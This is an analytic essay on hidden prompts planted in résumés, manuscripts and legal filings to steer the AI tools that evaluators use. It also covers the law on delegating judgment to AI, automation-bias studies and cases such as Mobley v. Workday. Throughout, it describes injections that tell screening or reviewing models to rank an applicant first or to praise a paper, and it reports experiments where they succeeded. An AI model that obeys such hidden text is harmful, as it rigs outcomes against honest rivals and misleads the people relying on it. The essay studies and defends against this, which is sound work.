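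Detection prompts can cause harm. Sören Auer, the computer scientist who mistook a NeurIPS prompt for one written by the paper's authors, told The Transmitter that he had initially rejected the paper because of it. He also argued that traps that presume bad faith damage the trust that reviewing depends on. A telltale phrase can also implicate an innocent reviewer. NeurIPS used "The claims of the paper", for example, which plenty of human reviewers might write.

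Hidden prompts meant to detect AI use are also less neutral when an author plants them than when a conference does. An author who catches a reviewer using AI can complain if the review is unfavourable and keep quiet if it is favourable. Over many papers, this would remove unfavourable AI reviews and leave favourable ones, which is roughly what a subversive prompt achieves. Organisers are better placed to run such tests because they have no stake in a particular paper and can check every review in the same way. An author who still wants to run one could tell an editor beforehand, without telling the reviewers.

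### Protection against a careless machine

The most sympathetic defence is self-protection. An applicant may reasonably fear that software will discard a good résumé for a silly reason and that no person will see it. *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026) describes job seekers with this fear. One participant thought employers' software could weed out "the best people for the job, just because they didn't use the right buzzwords", and asked ChatGPT which keywords the software would look for. Others worked out what a screening system might favour and tailored their applications to it.

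Those tactics are visible, so it is hard to show that hiding text is necessary. If software misses a skill because the résumé uses an unusual word for it, the applicant can add the usual word. Listing a real skill in hidden text is a fairly minor wrong, since at worst it corrects the software's mistake underhandedly. A hidden order to rank the applicant first goes much further, because it is meant to secure the top place whether or not the applicant deserves it.

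Self-defence generally justifies limited harm to an attacker, but not harm to a bystander. In hiring, almost all the harm falls on bystanders, the other applicants. Baxi and colleagues had the models rank ten applicants without ties, so one applicant could gain a place only if another lost one. In the equally qualified pools, the injector overtook applicants who were just as good. In the mixed pools, a less experienced applicant who hid an instruction moved up in 93% of runs with DeepSeek-V3.2. Nobody in those experiments was recovering a place that the software had unfairly taken away.

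The applicant also cannot argue that everyone should protect themselves this way, because the trick works only as long as most rivals don't use it. Widespread use would lead employers to add defences, which can wrongly reject honest applicants.

In peer review, the danger that authors want protection from is real, but it is probably smaller than they think because most AI reviewers are lenient. The hot-sauce researcher may well have been unlucky, and an author in that position deserves a fresh review, which a hidden demand for praise doesn't provide.

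### "Do not use AI to judge this"

A hidden prompt might say only that no AI should judge the document, without asking for a verdict. If it works, the model declines, and the evaluator has to read the document or find a workaround. Where a conference bans AI reviewing, the prompt asks only for what the rules already promise, and rivals lose nothing they were entitled to. Collu and colleagues describe the aim as making an "honest-but-lazy" reviewer think again. Judged by what it asks for, such a prompt is much closer to a detection prompt than to a demand for praise.

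A hidden prompt is harder to justify when the evaluator is allowed to use AI. Suppose an employer screens 250 applicants with software, and a hidden prompt in one résumé makes the software stop. A recruiter may read that résumé personally while the software scores the other 249. That applicant then gets closer attention than anyone else, though the prompt could easily backfire if the employer rejects unscored résumés. The applicant has also overridden the employer's decision to use software, which was the employer's to make. There may be good objections to that decision, but the applicant doesn't raise them with anyone by hiding an instruction.

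Hiding this message also gains very little. The hot-sauce researcher wanted secrecy because a reviewer who notices a prompt can work around it. But the reviewer is bound to notice a refusal, so the prompt stays secret only until it works. The same request could go in a visible line at the top of the document, where a person could read it too. For its 2026 conference, ICML gave authors an official way to ask. According to its *Intro LLM Policy*, they could require a review under the stricter of two policies, which bars reviewers from using AI, provided that any author who also reviewed was willing to follow it.

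An author who hid the request anyway would have taken a serious risk. ICML's 2026 *Peer-review Ethics* forbids "any attempts" at prompt injection, which it defines as inserting text intended to manipulate language models. It mentions a favourable review only as an example, and it doesn't repeat the 2025 exception for detection prompts. Read literally, the ban covers a hidden request for a human reader, and ICML can reject all the author's submissions as a penalty. That would be too harsh for a request the conference was willing to grant openly. Removing the text and warning the author would be fairer.

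### Carelessness is no defence to deceit

For well over a century, English courts have heard a similar excuse from people who misled someone and then argued that the victim should have checked. In *Redgrave v Hurd* (1881), a solicitor looking for a partner to join his practice and buy his house said the practice earned £300 a year, when it earned about £200. He offered the buyer papers that would have revealed the problem, but the buyer didn't read them. The Court of Appeal still let the buyer out of the contract. It awarded no damages because the buyer hadn't alleged that the solicitor knew the figure was false, so the case strictly concerns cancelling a contract.

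Modern courts take the same view of deliberate lies. In the UK Supreme Court's *Hayward v Zurich Insurance Company plc* (2016), an injured worker had exaggerated his disability. The insurer suspected him and had surveillance video, but settled for about £135,000. His neighbours later came forward, and a judge valued the claim at £14,720. The Supreme Court set the settlement aside, holding that a deceived person has "no duty to be careful, suspicious or diligent in research". It cited a judge who had said in 1895 that nobody owes a duty to inquire to the person who committed the fraud.

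The victim's carelessness doesn't reduce the damages either. In most negligence claims, an English court can cut an award to reflect the claimant's share of the fault. The House of Lords refused to do this for deceit in *Standard Chartered Bank v Pakistan National Shipping Corporation* (2002), which the Law Gazette's *Banking law* summarises. A bitumen seller had missed a shipping deadline, and its managing director helped arrange a backdated document to hide this. Standard Chartered paid out $1,155,000. The bank was also careless, because it paid despite knowing that some of the other papers had arrived late. It then tried to recover the money from a second bank by falsely saying that everything had arrived on time. The House of Lords still held the director liable for the whole loss.

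The bank's position closely resembles that of a reviewer who breaks a ban on AI and passes the result off as their own work. The bank had broken the terms it was supposed to apply and had tried to conceal this from the party relying on it. Earlier in the same litigation, the shipowners had argued that a claimant who itself attempts a deception shouldn't be able to sue. The Court of Appeal disagreed because the bank didn't need to rely on its own lie to prove that it had been lied to, according to The Independent's *Thursday law report* (1999).

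If the applicant in the invented case had hidden a false qualification, they therefore couldn't defend against the employer's claim by saying that the recruiter should have checked. The employer's knowledge that about 1% of résumés contain hidden text wouldn't help the applicant either, because *Hayward* treats suspicion very differently from knowledge. An employer that found the false qualification and hired the applicant anyway would usually have no case, because it wasn't misled. The rule also helps only a claimant who can prove a false statement, so it doesn't help against a bare order.

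### What the defences prove about the evaluator

The injectors are right to complain that some evaluators rely on AI when they shouldn't. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* reports that the 2026 conference detected 506 reviewers who used AI despite being assigned to a policy that forbade it. For 51 of them, more than half of their reviews were AI-generated. These figures include only the reviewers who were caught, and the organisers stressed that they weren't judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

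Institutions can be at fault too. If editors ignore a credible complaint about an AI-written review, the author has no proper remedy, and some authors will look for an improper one. Mamano concludes that authors, reviewers and editors all share the blame. That seems right, as long as blaming one party doesn't reduce the blame on the others. A reviewer can be fully to blame for not reading a paper while its author is fully to blame for trying to rig the result. The author's grievance is better treated as a reason for a lighter penalty, especially if no written rule mentioned hidden prompts at the time.

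How much the defences prove also depends on what the evaluator promised. A reviewer who agreed not to use AI is at fault as soon as they paste the paper into an AI tool, whether or not it contains a hidden prompt. The recruiter in the invented case made no such promise and used the tool the employer supplied, so any fault lies in accepting its ranking without checking it. Under *Hayward*, the applicant can't use that carelessness as a defence against the employer, but *Hayward* doesn't stop the rival, who deceived nobody, from complaining about it.

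## What does the person who delegated the judgment owe?

The rival in the invented case can complain that the recruiter accepted a ranking without checking it. Many professions allow their members to delegate a task but still hold them responsible for the judgment. Under international auditing standards, for example, an auditor who relies on an outside expert's valuation still has sole responsibility for the audit opinion. Similar rules apply to doctors who delegate care, judges who use AI and peer reviewers who get help with a review.

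The rule means that professionals have to answer for the result and can't simply blame the assistant, but they don't have to guarantee that the result is right. A solicitor who supervises a trainee properly but misses a well-concealed mistake has usually done nothing wrong. The rule leaves open how much a delegator has to check, and this is hard to decide for hidden prompts because injectors write them to escape notice. Most recruiters don't belong to a licensed profession, so their duties come from their employment contracts and the general law.

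### What lawyers have to check

Lawyers have unusually detailed guidance, because many of them have filed documents citing cases that an AI system invented. In July 2024, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 applied lawyers' existing duties, including competence, candour and supervision, to generative AI. Lawyers may use AI to begin work but may not rely on it alone for anything that needs professional judgment. How much they have to check depends on the tool and the task. In one of the opinion's examples, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts doesn't necessarily have to read them all if they have tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate.

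Testing the tool on a sample of documents is reasonable advice for ordinary mistakes but poor protection against hidden prompts. If a tool misreads one contract in 50 at random, a sample gives a fair idea of the risk. But someone who hides a prompt chooses which contract the tool will misread and in whose favour, so a test on 20 contracts without hidden prompts gives no warning about the one that contains one.

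The leading English decision is the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases together. In one, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a housing dispute. In the other, a claim against a bank for about £89 million, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research by his client, who had used AI. The court called the risks of using AI for legal research "now well known" and held that lawyers must check such research against authoritative sources before using it. Lawyers who delegate the research, even to a junior colleague who uses AI, remain responsible for checking it, just as they would have to check a trainee's work.

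The court referred the lawyers to their regulators but did not start contempt proceedings. It also told law firm partners and heads of barristers' chambers to take "practical and effective measures" to ensure everyone understands these duties, as New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports.

English courts may not add much to this. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, proposes in its interim report *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) that no one should have to declare using AI for tasks such as spell checking and transcription. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the report suggests that lawyers' existing duties may be enough for pleadings and written arguments. The council expected to publish its final report later in 2026, according to Weightmans' *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents*.

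These rules mainly concern documents that lawyers write with AI, but hidden prompts appear in documents that lawyers use AI to read. LawFuel's *Is This Hidden AI Prompt a New Problem for Lawyers?* (2026) makes this point about the Elliott case and advises firms to treat all outside documents as untrusted when they use AI for disclosure, due diligence or contract review. Checking an AI summary for false statements isn't enough, because a manipulated summary can contain only true sentences and still leave out the opponent's weakest point. The lawyer has to read the original document first and then check what the summary omits.

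### Negligence, step by step

A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and a loss. The clearest claim against a delegator would come from the delegator's own client. Suppose English law applied and the hidden text in the Parauapebas petition had worked, so that the farm owner's lawyer filed a weak reply drafted by a chatbot.

The lawyer agreed to act for the farm owner, and so clearly had a duty to take reasonable care of the owner's interests, including financial ones. Whether the lawyer breached that duty depends on what a reasonably competent lawyer would have done. Filing a chatbot's reply without reading the petition falls below that standard, whether or not the petition contains hidden text. A lawyer who read the petition carefully, used the chatbot for a first draft and then overlooked one missing argument would have a much better defence.

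To prove causation, the farm owner would have to show that a careful lawyer would have filed a better reply. The lawyer might argue that the other side's trick was the real cause. English courts rejected a similar argument in *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), where a decorator left a house unlocked while he went out for wallpaper and a thief stole the owner's jewellery. The decorator had to pay, because keeping thieves out was the reason for locking the door. Likewise, if part of the reason for checking documents is that opponents may tamper with them, an opponent's tampering doesn't excuse the failure to check.

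The client's loss is the value of the chance they lost. If £100,000 was at stake, and the farm owner had a 60% chance of winning with a good reply and a 20% chance with the weak one, an English court could award 40% of £100,000, or £40,000. US courts generally require the client to prove that they would have won.

The recruiter in the invented case owes a similar duty to the employer under the employment contract. An employer could in theory sue a recruiter whose carelessness led to a bad hire, but it is far more likely to discipline or dismiss the recruiter.

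### Why the rejected candidate will probably lose

The rival must first show that the recruiter owed them a duty of care, and the recruiter probably didn't. Courts readily impose a duty not to injure people or damage their property, but they are much more reluctant to impose one when the only loss is financial. In those cases they usually require a special relationship in which the defendant took on responsibility towards the claimant.

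One reason for the reluctance is that financial losses can spread without limit. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), the American judge Benjamin Cardozo worried about exposing careless accountants to claims from an "indeterminate class" of people. That worry has little force here, because there were at most 250 applicants for one job, and one person lost $60,000.

Two other objections are stronger. The first is that the recruiter works for the employer, whose interests often conflict with those of applicants. The second is that a private employer can choose among applicants at random, or for almost any reason that discrimination law doesn't forbid. If applicants have no right to selection on merit, it is hard to see why they should have a right to a carefully checked ranking.

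English courts have made exceptions for people whose prospects depended on someone else's work. In *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994), the House of Lords held that an employer owed a former worker a duty of care when it wrote his reference. In *White v Jones* (1995), a solicitor delayed preparing a will until it was too late, and the client's two daughters, who had each lost £9,000, could sue although they weren't the solicitor's clients. A rival could build on these cases, but neither fits well, because a recruiter has no similar link with an applicant. The employer in *Spring* was writing about its own former worker, and the client in *White* wanted the daughters to get the money, so the solicitor's duty to them didn't conflict with the duty to the client.

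A contract would change this. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), a woman was one of 50 finalists competing for 12 acting engagements, and the organiser failed to give her a reasonable opportunity to attend the selection interview. She could not prove that she would have won, but the Court of Appeal upheld an award of £100 for the lost chance. She had a contract with the organiser. Job applicants rarely have one with the employer, but someone who pays to enter a competition might have one with its organiser. If the competition's rules promise that a human judge will read every entry, a judge who lets a chatbot do it would put the organiser in breach.

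### What reasonable care requires now

Courts judge carelessness by what people could have known at the time. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two patients were paralysed in 1947 after disinfectant seeped through invisible cracks into glass ampoules of anaesthetic. The court held that the hospital had not been negligent, because nobody knew then that this could happen. Lord Denning added that doing the same thing once the danger was known would be negligent.

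By the same reasoning, the July 2025 publicity about hidden prompts raised the standard for people who assess documents for a living, and raised it less for someone who hires one employee every few years.

The best precaution is to read the document. A reader may notice that the score is too high for the visible text, even without seeing the white text hidden on a white page. A peer reviewer with one paper has no good reason to skip this. A recruiter with 250 résumés would need more than four hours to spend a minute on each, so reading only some of them may be reasonable.

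The recruiter should then read the résumés just below the cut-off as well as those above it. An applicant whose hidden prompt succeeds pushes each person they overtake down by only one place, unless the prompt also changes how the tool ranks everyone else. Hidden text is likely in only two or three of the 250 résumés, so a recruiter with a shortlist of ten who reads down to fifteenth place would probably see everyone pushed off the shortlist. Reading those five extra résumés would take about five minutes.

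A delegator can also compare the visible page with the text that software extracts from it. For one document, they can copy everything into a plain text editor, which removes colour and font size. Larger batches need a scanner like the one Zhang and colleagues built. The delegator should look at any mismatch before accusing anyone. Telling the AI to ignore instructions in the document is a much weaker precaution, because the chatbots that Tomazini and colleagues tested often changed their recommendations anyway.

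A well-known American test helps to decide when leaving out a precaution is careless. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a bad hire would cost the employer $20,000. Scanning 250 résumés costs about 2.5 cents, and half an hour reviewing the flagged files costs perhaps $20. The check is then worth making if it has more than a one in 1,000 chance of preventing a bad hire. The calculation leaves out the rival's $60,000 because the recruiter probably owes the rival no duty.

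The delegator can also limit the AI's influence on the final judgment by writing down a provisional verdict before opening the AI's score, then changing it only for a reason they can find in the document itself.

Finally, the delegator should record which tool they used, what it produced and what they had read by then. These records could help someone suing the delegator, but a verdict dated before the delegator saw the AI's score is also the best evidence that the hidden text didn't determine their verdict.

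### Does it matter that a human made the decision?

Institutions often answer complaints about AI by pointing out that a human made the final decision. In one survey, 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). Applicants value having a human decide. In an experiment with 1,919 job seekers, reported in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), participants chose a process 60% of the time when a human decided after an AI suggestion, and 32% of the time when AI decided alone.

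Human review may be less effective than people who delegate judgments to AI think. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people in the United States screen candidates for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Four candidates were equally qualified, two of them white men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and the fifth was unqualified. Participants worked alone in the first round, and in the other three they saw recommendations they believed came from an AI system. The researchers controlled how strongly those recommendations favoured one racial group. The table shows the results for well-paid jobs.

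| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favoured non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Only non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants followed the AI almost exactly unless its bias was extreme, and even then they resisted only a little. Rating its advice as low quality didn't reliably protect them. Participants who did so were still about 45% less likely to favour white candidates for well-paid jobs when the AI recommended only non-white ones.

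Because the four main candidates were equally qualified, participants could follow the AI without choosing a worse one. The experiment therefore shows that AI advice can determine which of several equally good applicants people choose, and a human reviewer would probably accept the result if a hidden prompt lifted one of them. It doesn't show that people would accept a clearly weaker candidate on the AI's advice, since the AI never recommended the unqualified one. Participants still picked that candidate in 345 of 2,300 rounds, and the researchers excluded those rounds. Many of these online participants were evidently not reading closely, and professional recruiters might do better.

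A study of radiologists suggests that experts also follow advice that is plainly wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. If hidden text fooled a screening tool only occasionally, its users would have even less reason to doubt it.

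Training doesn't solve the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI course diagnosed fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. About 70% did, and those who received advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower.

Professionals don't always defer to AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues gave 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany recommendations from a fair or a discriminatory AI. The participants largely ignored the advice, according to the EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision making* (2024), but they were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Ignoring advice this indiscriminately is little protection against hidden prompts, because a reviewer helps only by overriding bad recommendations more often than good ones. Overriding good ones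 can make decisions worse. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a study across 15 service firms in which managers who more often made exceptions to hiring recommendations tended to get worse hires.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, doctors assisted by a chatbot wrote notes almost indistinguishable from those of doctors working without it. A likely explanation is that these doctors had the patient in front of them. A recruiter who sees only a list of scores has no comparable source of information.

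These findings support reading the document before seeing the AI's verdict. Earlier experiments summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that people rely less on bad advice if they have to decide first, and that the AI's explanations can increase over-reliance but help when they are easy to check. Deciding first isn't a complete solution. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants playing hiring managers made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again. They knew something about each candidate that the AI did not, but seeing its reasoning made them use that knowledge less. A persuasive justification produced by a hidden prompt could have the same effect.

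More time and better incentives also help. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) analysed a real recruitment platform and found that recruiters produced lists with less gender bias than AI alone, and that more deliberation made the lists fairer still. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people with access to mostly wrong AI advice became far more confident. When the researchers paid for accuracy, participants consulted the AI less and overrode it more. This is some evidence that holding delegators responsible would make them more careful, though the payments only reduced the problem.

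How much "a human made the decision" means depends on whether that person read the document, formed a view, and had the time and authority to disagree with the AI. It means very little if the person only glanced at a ranking and clicked "accept".

### When the delegator is a moral crumple zone

Making the delegator responsible can be unfair for the same reasons that human review often fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system goes wrong, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control. The operator becomes a "moral crumple zone" who absorbs the blame and protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

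One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and the press blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank's misleading reading. Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Journalists focused on the pilots' failure to recover from a stall, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other aircraft.

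The professional rule on delegation is much like US aviation rules, which make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. Elish objects that control has moved to the autopilot while responsibility has stayed with the pilot. The objection is weaker for a lawyer, who can usually put the AI tool aside and read the document, whereas a pilot can't take the automation out of an Airbus.

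The idea fits a recruiter whose employer requires them to use a screening tool, shows them only the scores, gives them a few minutes per vacancy and expects them to follow the ranking. If hidden text leads to a bad hire, the employer can say that a human made the final decision, and fire the recruiter. Aylin Caliskan, the University of Washington study's senior author, said she did not want to "place all the responsibility on people using AI".

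It doesn't fit a reviewer who secretly pastes a manuscript into a chatbot, or a lawyer who files an AI-drafted reply without reading the petition. Being deceived may make them less blameworthy than the injector, but they set up the arrangement themselves and could have done the work properly.

Operators who had no control over a failure are not always blamed for it. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25 radiation machine led technicians to give patients massive overdoses. The display indicated that no dose had been delivered, so the technicians had no way of knowing. The blame went mainly to the manufacturer. Elish suggests this was partly because the accidents became public only after investigators had spent months looking into the cause. An employer that discovers a hidden prompt should similarly find out what the recruiter could see and do before deciding whom to discipline.

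The recruiter in the invented case falls between these examples. They couldn't have seen the hidden text on the page, so it would be unfair to blame them for missing it. If they had time to open the top few résumés and permission to depart from the ranking, it is fair to blame them for not looking. If they had neither, the most they owed was to tell the employer that nobody was really checking the tool's results. An employer that ignored this warning would deserve most of the blame for the next manipulated ranking.

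## What does an employer answer for when its screening tool is manipulated?

The recruiter in the invented case may have had no time to check the ranking, but the employer chose the tool, set the workload and rejected the rival in its own name. It can't avoid responsibility for the decision by blaming the software. But to recover the $60,000, the rival must also show that the employer broke a rule, and private employers are generally free to hire the wrong person.

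### How the ranking becomes the employer's act

Employers are usually held liable for wrongs their staff commit through vicarious liability. English courts ask whether the wrongdoer was an employee, or in a similar position, and whether the wrong was closely connected with the job. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), an auditor with a grudge had published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues. The UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket was not liable because he was pursuing a private vendetta, which was not closely connected with his job. A recruiter who accepts a screening tool's ranking, by contrast, is doing an ordinary part of the job.

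But the recruiter probably owed the rival no duty of care, in which case the recruiter committed no wrong for the employer to answer for. The employer can't be vicariously liable for the tool either, because software isn't a legal person. The vendor is a legal person, but it is normally an independent contractor, and a business isn't usually vicariously liable for its contractors.

A simpler approach is to treat the tool's output as the employer's own. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, did this with an airline's chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that passengers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. But the airline didn't allow applications after travel, as another page of its website explained. Moffatt bought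 two tickets and applied for the reduction, which Air Canada refused.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information given by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

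The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning on this point is hard to fault and applies just as well to an employer that uses a screening tool. Its help to the rival is limited, though, because Rivers found Air Canada liable specifically for negligent misrepresentation. That requires a duty of care, a misleading statement, carelessness, and a loss caused by reasonably relying on the statement. He didn't hold that a company must pay for every mistake its software makes. The duty came from the relationship between a business and its customer, and Moffatt had relied on the chatbot's answer by buying tickets, whereas the rival never saw the ranking and so didn't rely on it. Nobody had tampered with the chatbot, either. If an outsider had, Air Canada could at least have argued that it took reasonable care and was tricked.

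A claim of negligent misrepresentation could still help some applicants. Rivers took the legal test from *Queen v. Cognos* (1993), a hiring case. Douglas Queen left a secure job in Calgary and moved to Ottawa after an interviewer described a major project without mentioning that its funding wasn't guaranteed. The Supreme Court of Canada held the employer liable. An employer that assures applicants a person reads every application, while its software rejects most of them unread, takes a similar risk. An applicant who turned down another job because of that assurance might have a claim, though few could prove it.

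### Choosing and supervising the tool badly

An employer can also be negligent in its own right. In *Bottomley v Todmorden Cricket Club* (2003), a club engaged a stunt team for a pyrotechnic display without properly checking that it was competent and insured. A volunteer helper was badly hurt, and the Court of Appeal held the club liable for its own carelessness in choosing the team. An employer would be careless in a comparable way if it bought a screening tool without asking how the vendor had tested it against hidden text, or kept using the tool after recruiters reported strange rankings. Employers can't easily argue that no protection exists, because hireEZ already runs both of Zhang and colleagues' detectors in its live systems.

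But the volunteer suffered a physical injury, while the rival has lost only money. The employer can therefore argue, like the recruiter, that it doesn't owe the people it rejects a duty to choose carefully. A court that accepted this argument would have to dismiss the rival's negligence claim, even if the employer had bought an untested tool and ignored every warning about it.

Someone the new employee injures has a much better claim. Many US states hold employers liable for negligent hiring if they should have discovered that an employee was dangerous or unfit for the job. In *Ponticas v. K.M.S. Investments* (1983), the owner and operator of an apartment complex gave a manager a passkey without properly checking his background. The manager had convictions for violent crime, and he raped a tenant. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the owner and operator.

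Suppose a care home hires an unqualified nurse because hidden text in the application led its screening tool to treat the nurse as licensed. An injured patient could argue that a reasonable employer would have confirmed the licence with the body that issues it. Blaming the software would be a weak defence, because the home could have confirmed the licence without it. Employers hiring for jobs like these face a much greater legal risk from injured patients or customers than from rejected applicants.

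### Mobley v. Workday

The leading case on responsibility for screening software concerns discrimination. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used software from Workday, a large vendor. He says they all turned him down, often within minutes (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

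The main US federal laws against job discrimination apply to employers, employment agencies and employers' agents. Mobley first argued that Workday was an employment agency, and the court dismissed that complaint. His second complaint added that employers had made Workday their agent by handing it part of their selection process. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws, supported him on both points.

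Judge Rita Lin accepted the agency argument in July 2024. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, she found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated a traditional hiring function to the software, which recommended some candidates and rejected others. She wrote that treating software and human decision-makers differently "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". Before the hearing, she had asked the parties who would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold a tool that screened out everyone who had attended a historically Black college.

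The ruling doesn't make every software company an agent. According to Seyfarth, another law firm, Lin accepted that spreadsheets and email systems don't qualify because employers haven't delegated any responsibility to them. She also rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency, since Mobley had found the job advertisements himself. She dismissed the intentional discrimination claims because knowing that a tool has adverse effects isn't the same as intending them. That left the disparate impact claims, which concern practices that disadvantage a protected group, whatever their purpose.

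The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, May 2025) let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Workday had argued that it didn't recommend applicants, so nobody could belong to such a group. Judge Lin pointed to Workday's Candidate Skills Match tool, which compares an applicant's skills with a job posting and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She held that the software didn't have to reject anyone automatically, because the claim was that it took part in the decision.

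Both sides had setbacks in 2026. In January, Lin said evidence indicated that the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. HR Dive reports that Workday argued the same month that federal age law doesn't let job applicants sue over disparate impact, as two federal appeals courts have held. Lin allowed the age claims to continue, and in July refused to let Workday appeal immediately. On 22 June she also allowed claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that under that law an agent is directly liable for its own part in hiring, so Workday's liability doesn't depend on its customers'.

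More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November Workday asked Lin to break up the group and to refuse wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored the vast majority of those people, and that it is a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". It also says applicants reported the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as from the nearly 500 that hadn't. Those outcomes were rejection or silence, which is how most job applications end anyway, so the comparison is fairly weak evidence. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

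Workday's defence should worry employers, because if the court agrees that its customers made the decisions, rejected applicants will have to sue those customers. Epstein Becker Green notes that the court hasn't been asked how far employers are liable for relying on a vendor. Sellers quotes a lawyer who thinks the EEOC would hold employers liable for their vendors' mistakes, but the lawyer was discussing bias, and federal policy has since changed. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. Private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still use it.

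### Does that reasoning cover hidden prompts?

Lin's reasoning about delegation would apply equally to a manipulated ranking, because an employer that lets software decide who gets an interview has delegated the same function whether the ranking is biased, mistaken or rigged. Connecticut has gone further with a statute that, since 1 October 2026, has barred employers from using their reliance on automated tools as a defence to a discrimination claim, according to Mills (2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

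But the rival still needs to show unlawful discrimination. In the 2025 order, Lin described the alleged harm as having to compete "on unequal footing" because of discriminatory recommendations. The rival also competed on an unequal footing, but the cause was another applicant's cheating. Discrimination law forbids only unfairness connected with characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability.

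A disparate-impact claim might be possible if the people who hide prompts come mostly from one group. Suppose an employer has equal numbers of male and female applicants and would normally interview five of each. Two other men hide prompts and get interviews, displacing one man and one woman. The employer now interviews six men and four women, so the women's success rate is 67% of the men's. US regulators have traditionally treated anything below 80% as a warning sign. The gap in a single vacancy could easily be chance, but the same pattern across hundreds of vacancies would be statistically significant.

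The example assumes that only men hide prompts and that the prompts always work, so real effects would be smaller. Only about 1% of résumés contain hidden text, and far fewer contain hidden commands, so an overall disparity would be hard to detect. A woman who lost her place this way would also need evidence from many vacancies to support a complaint about one. The employer or vendor may have run tests that would help her, but she might not get the results. In June 2026 the court in *Mobley* held that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data, and a company whose lawyers commission its tests for hidden prompts might claim the same protection.

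A rival who applied for a government job may have a better claim, because some public employers must appoint on merit. Article 33(2) of Germany's constitution gives every German equal access to public office according to aptitude, qualifications and professional achievement. A rejected candidate can ask a court to stop an appointment if the selection was defective, and a ranking rigged by a competitor would be a serious defect. But the candidate usually has to act before the appointment takes effect, and the hidden text may not be discovered by then.

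### Rules on automated decisions

Europe and California have rules specifically for automated decisions. They give applicants more information and sometimes a human review, but only some of the rules let a rejected applicant sue.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | What the rival can do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, employers' duties | Apply from 2 December 2027 | Complain to a regulator, but not claim compensation under the Act |
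| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | In force | Seek an explanation or human review, complain, or sue for compensation |
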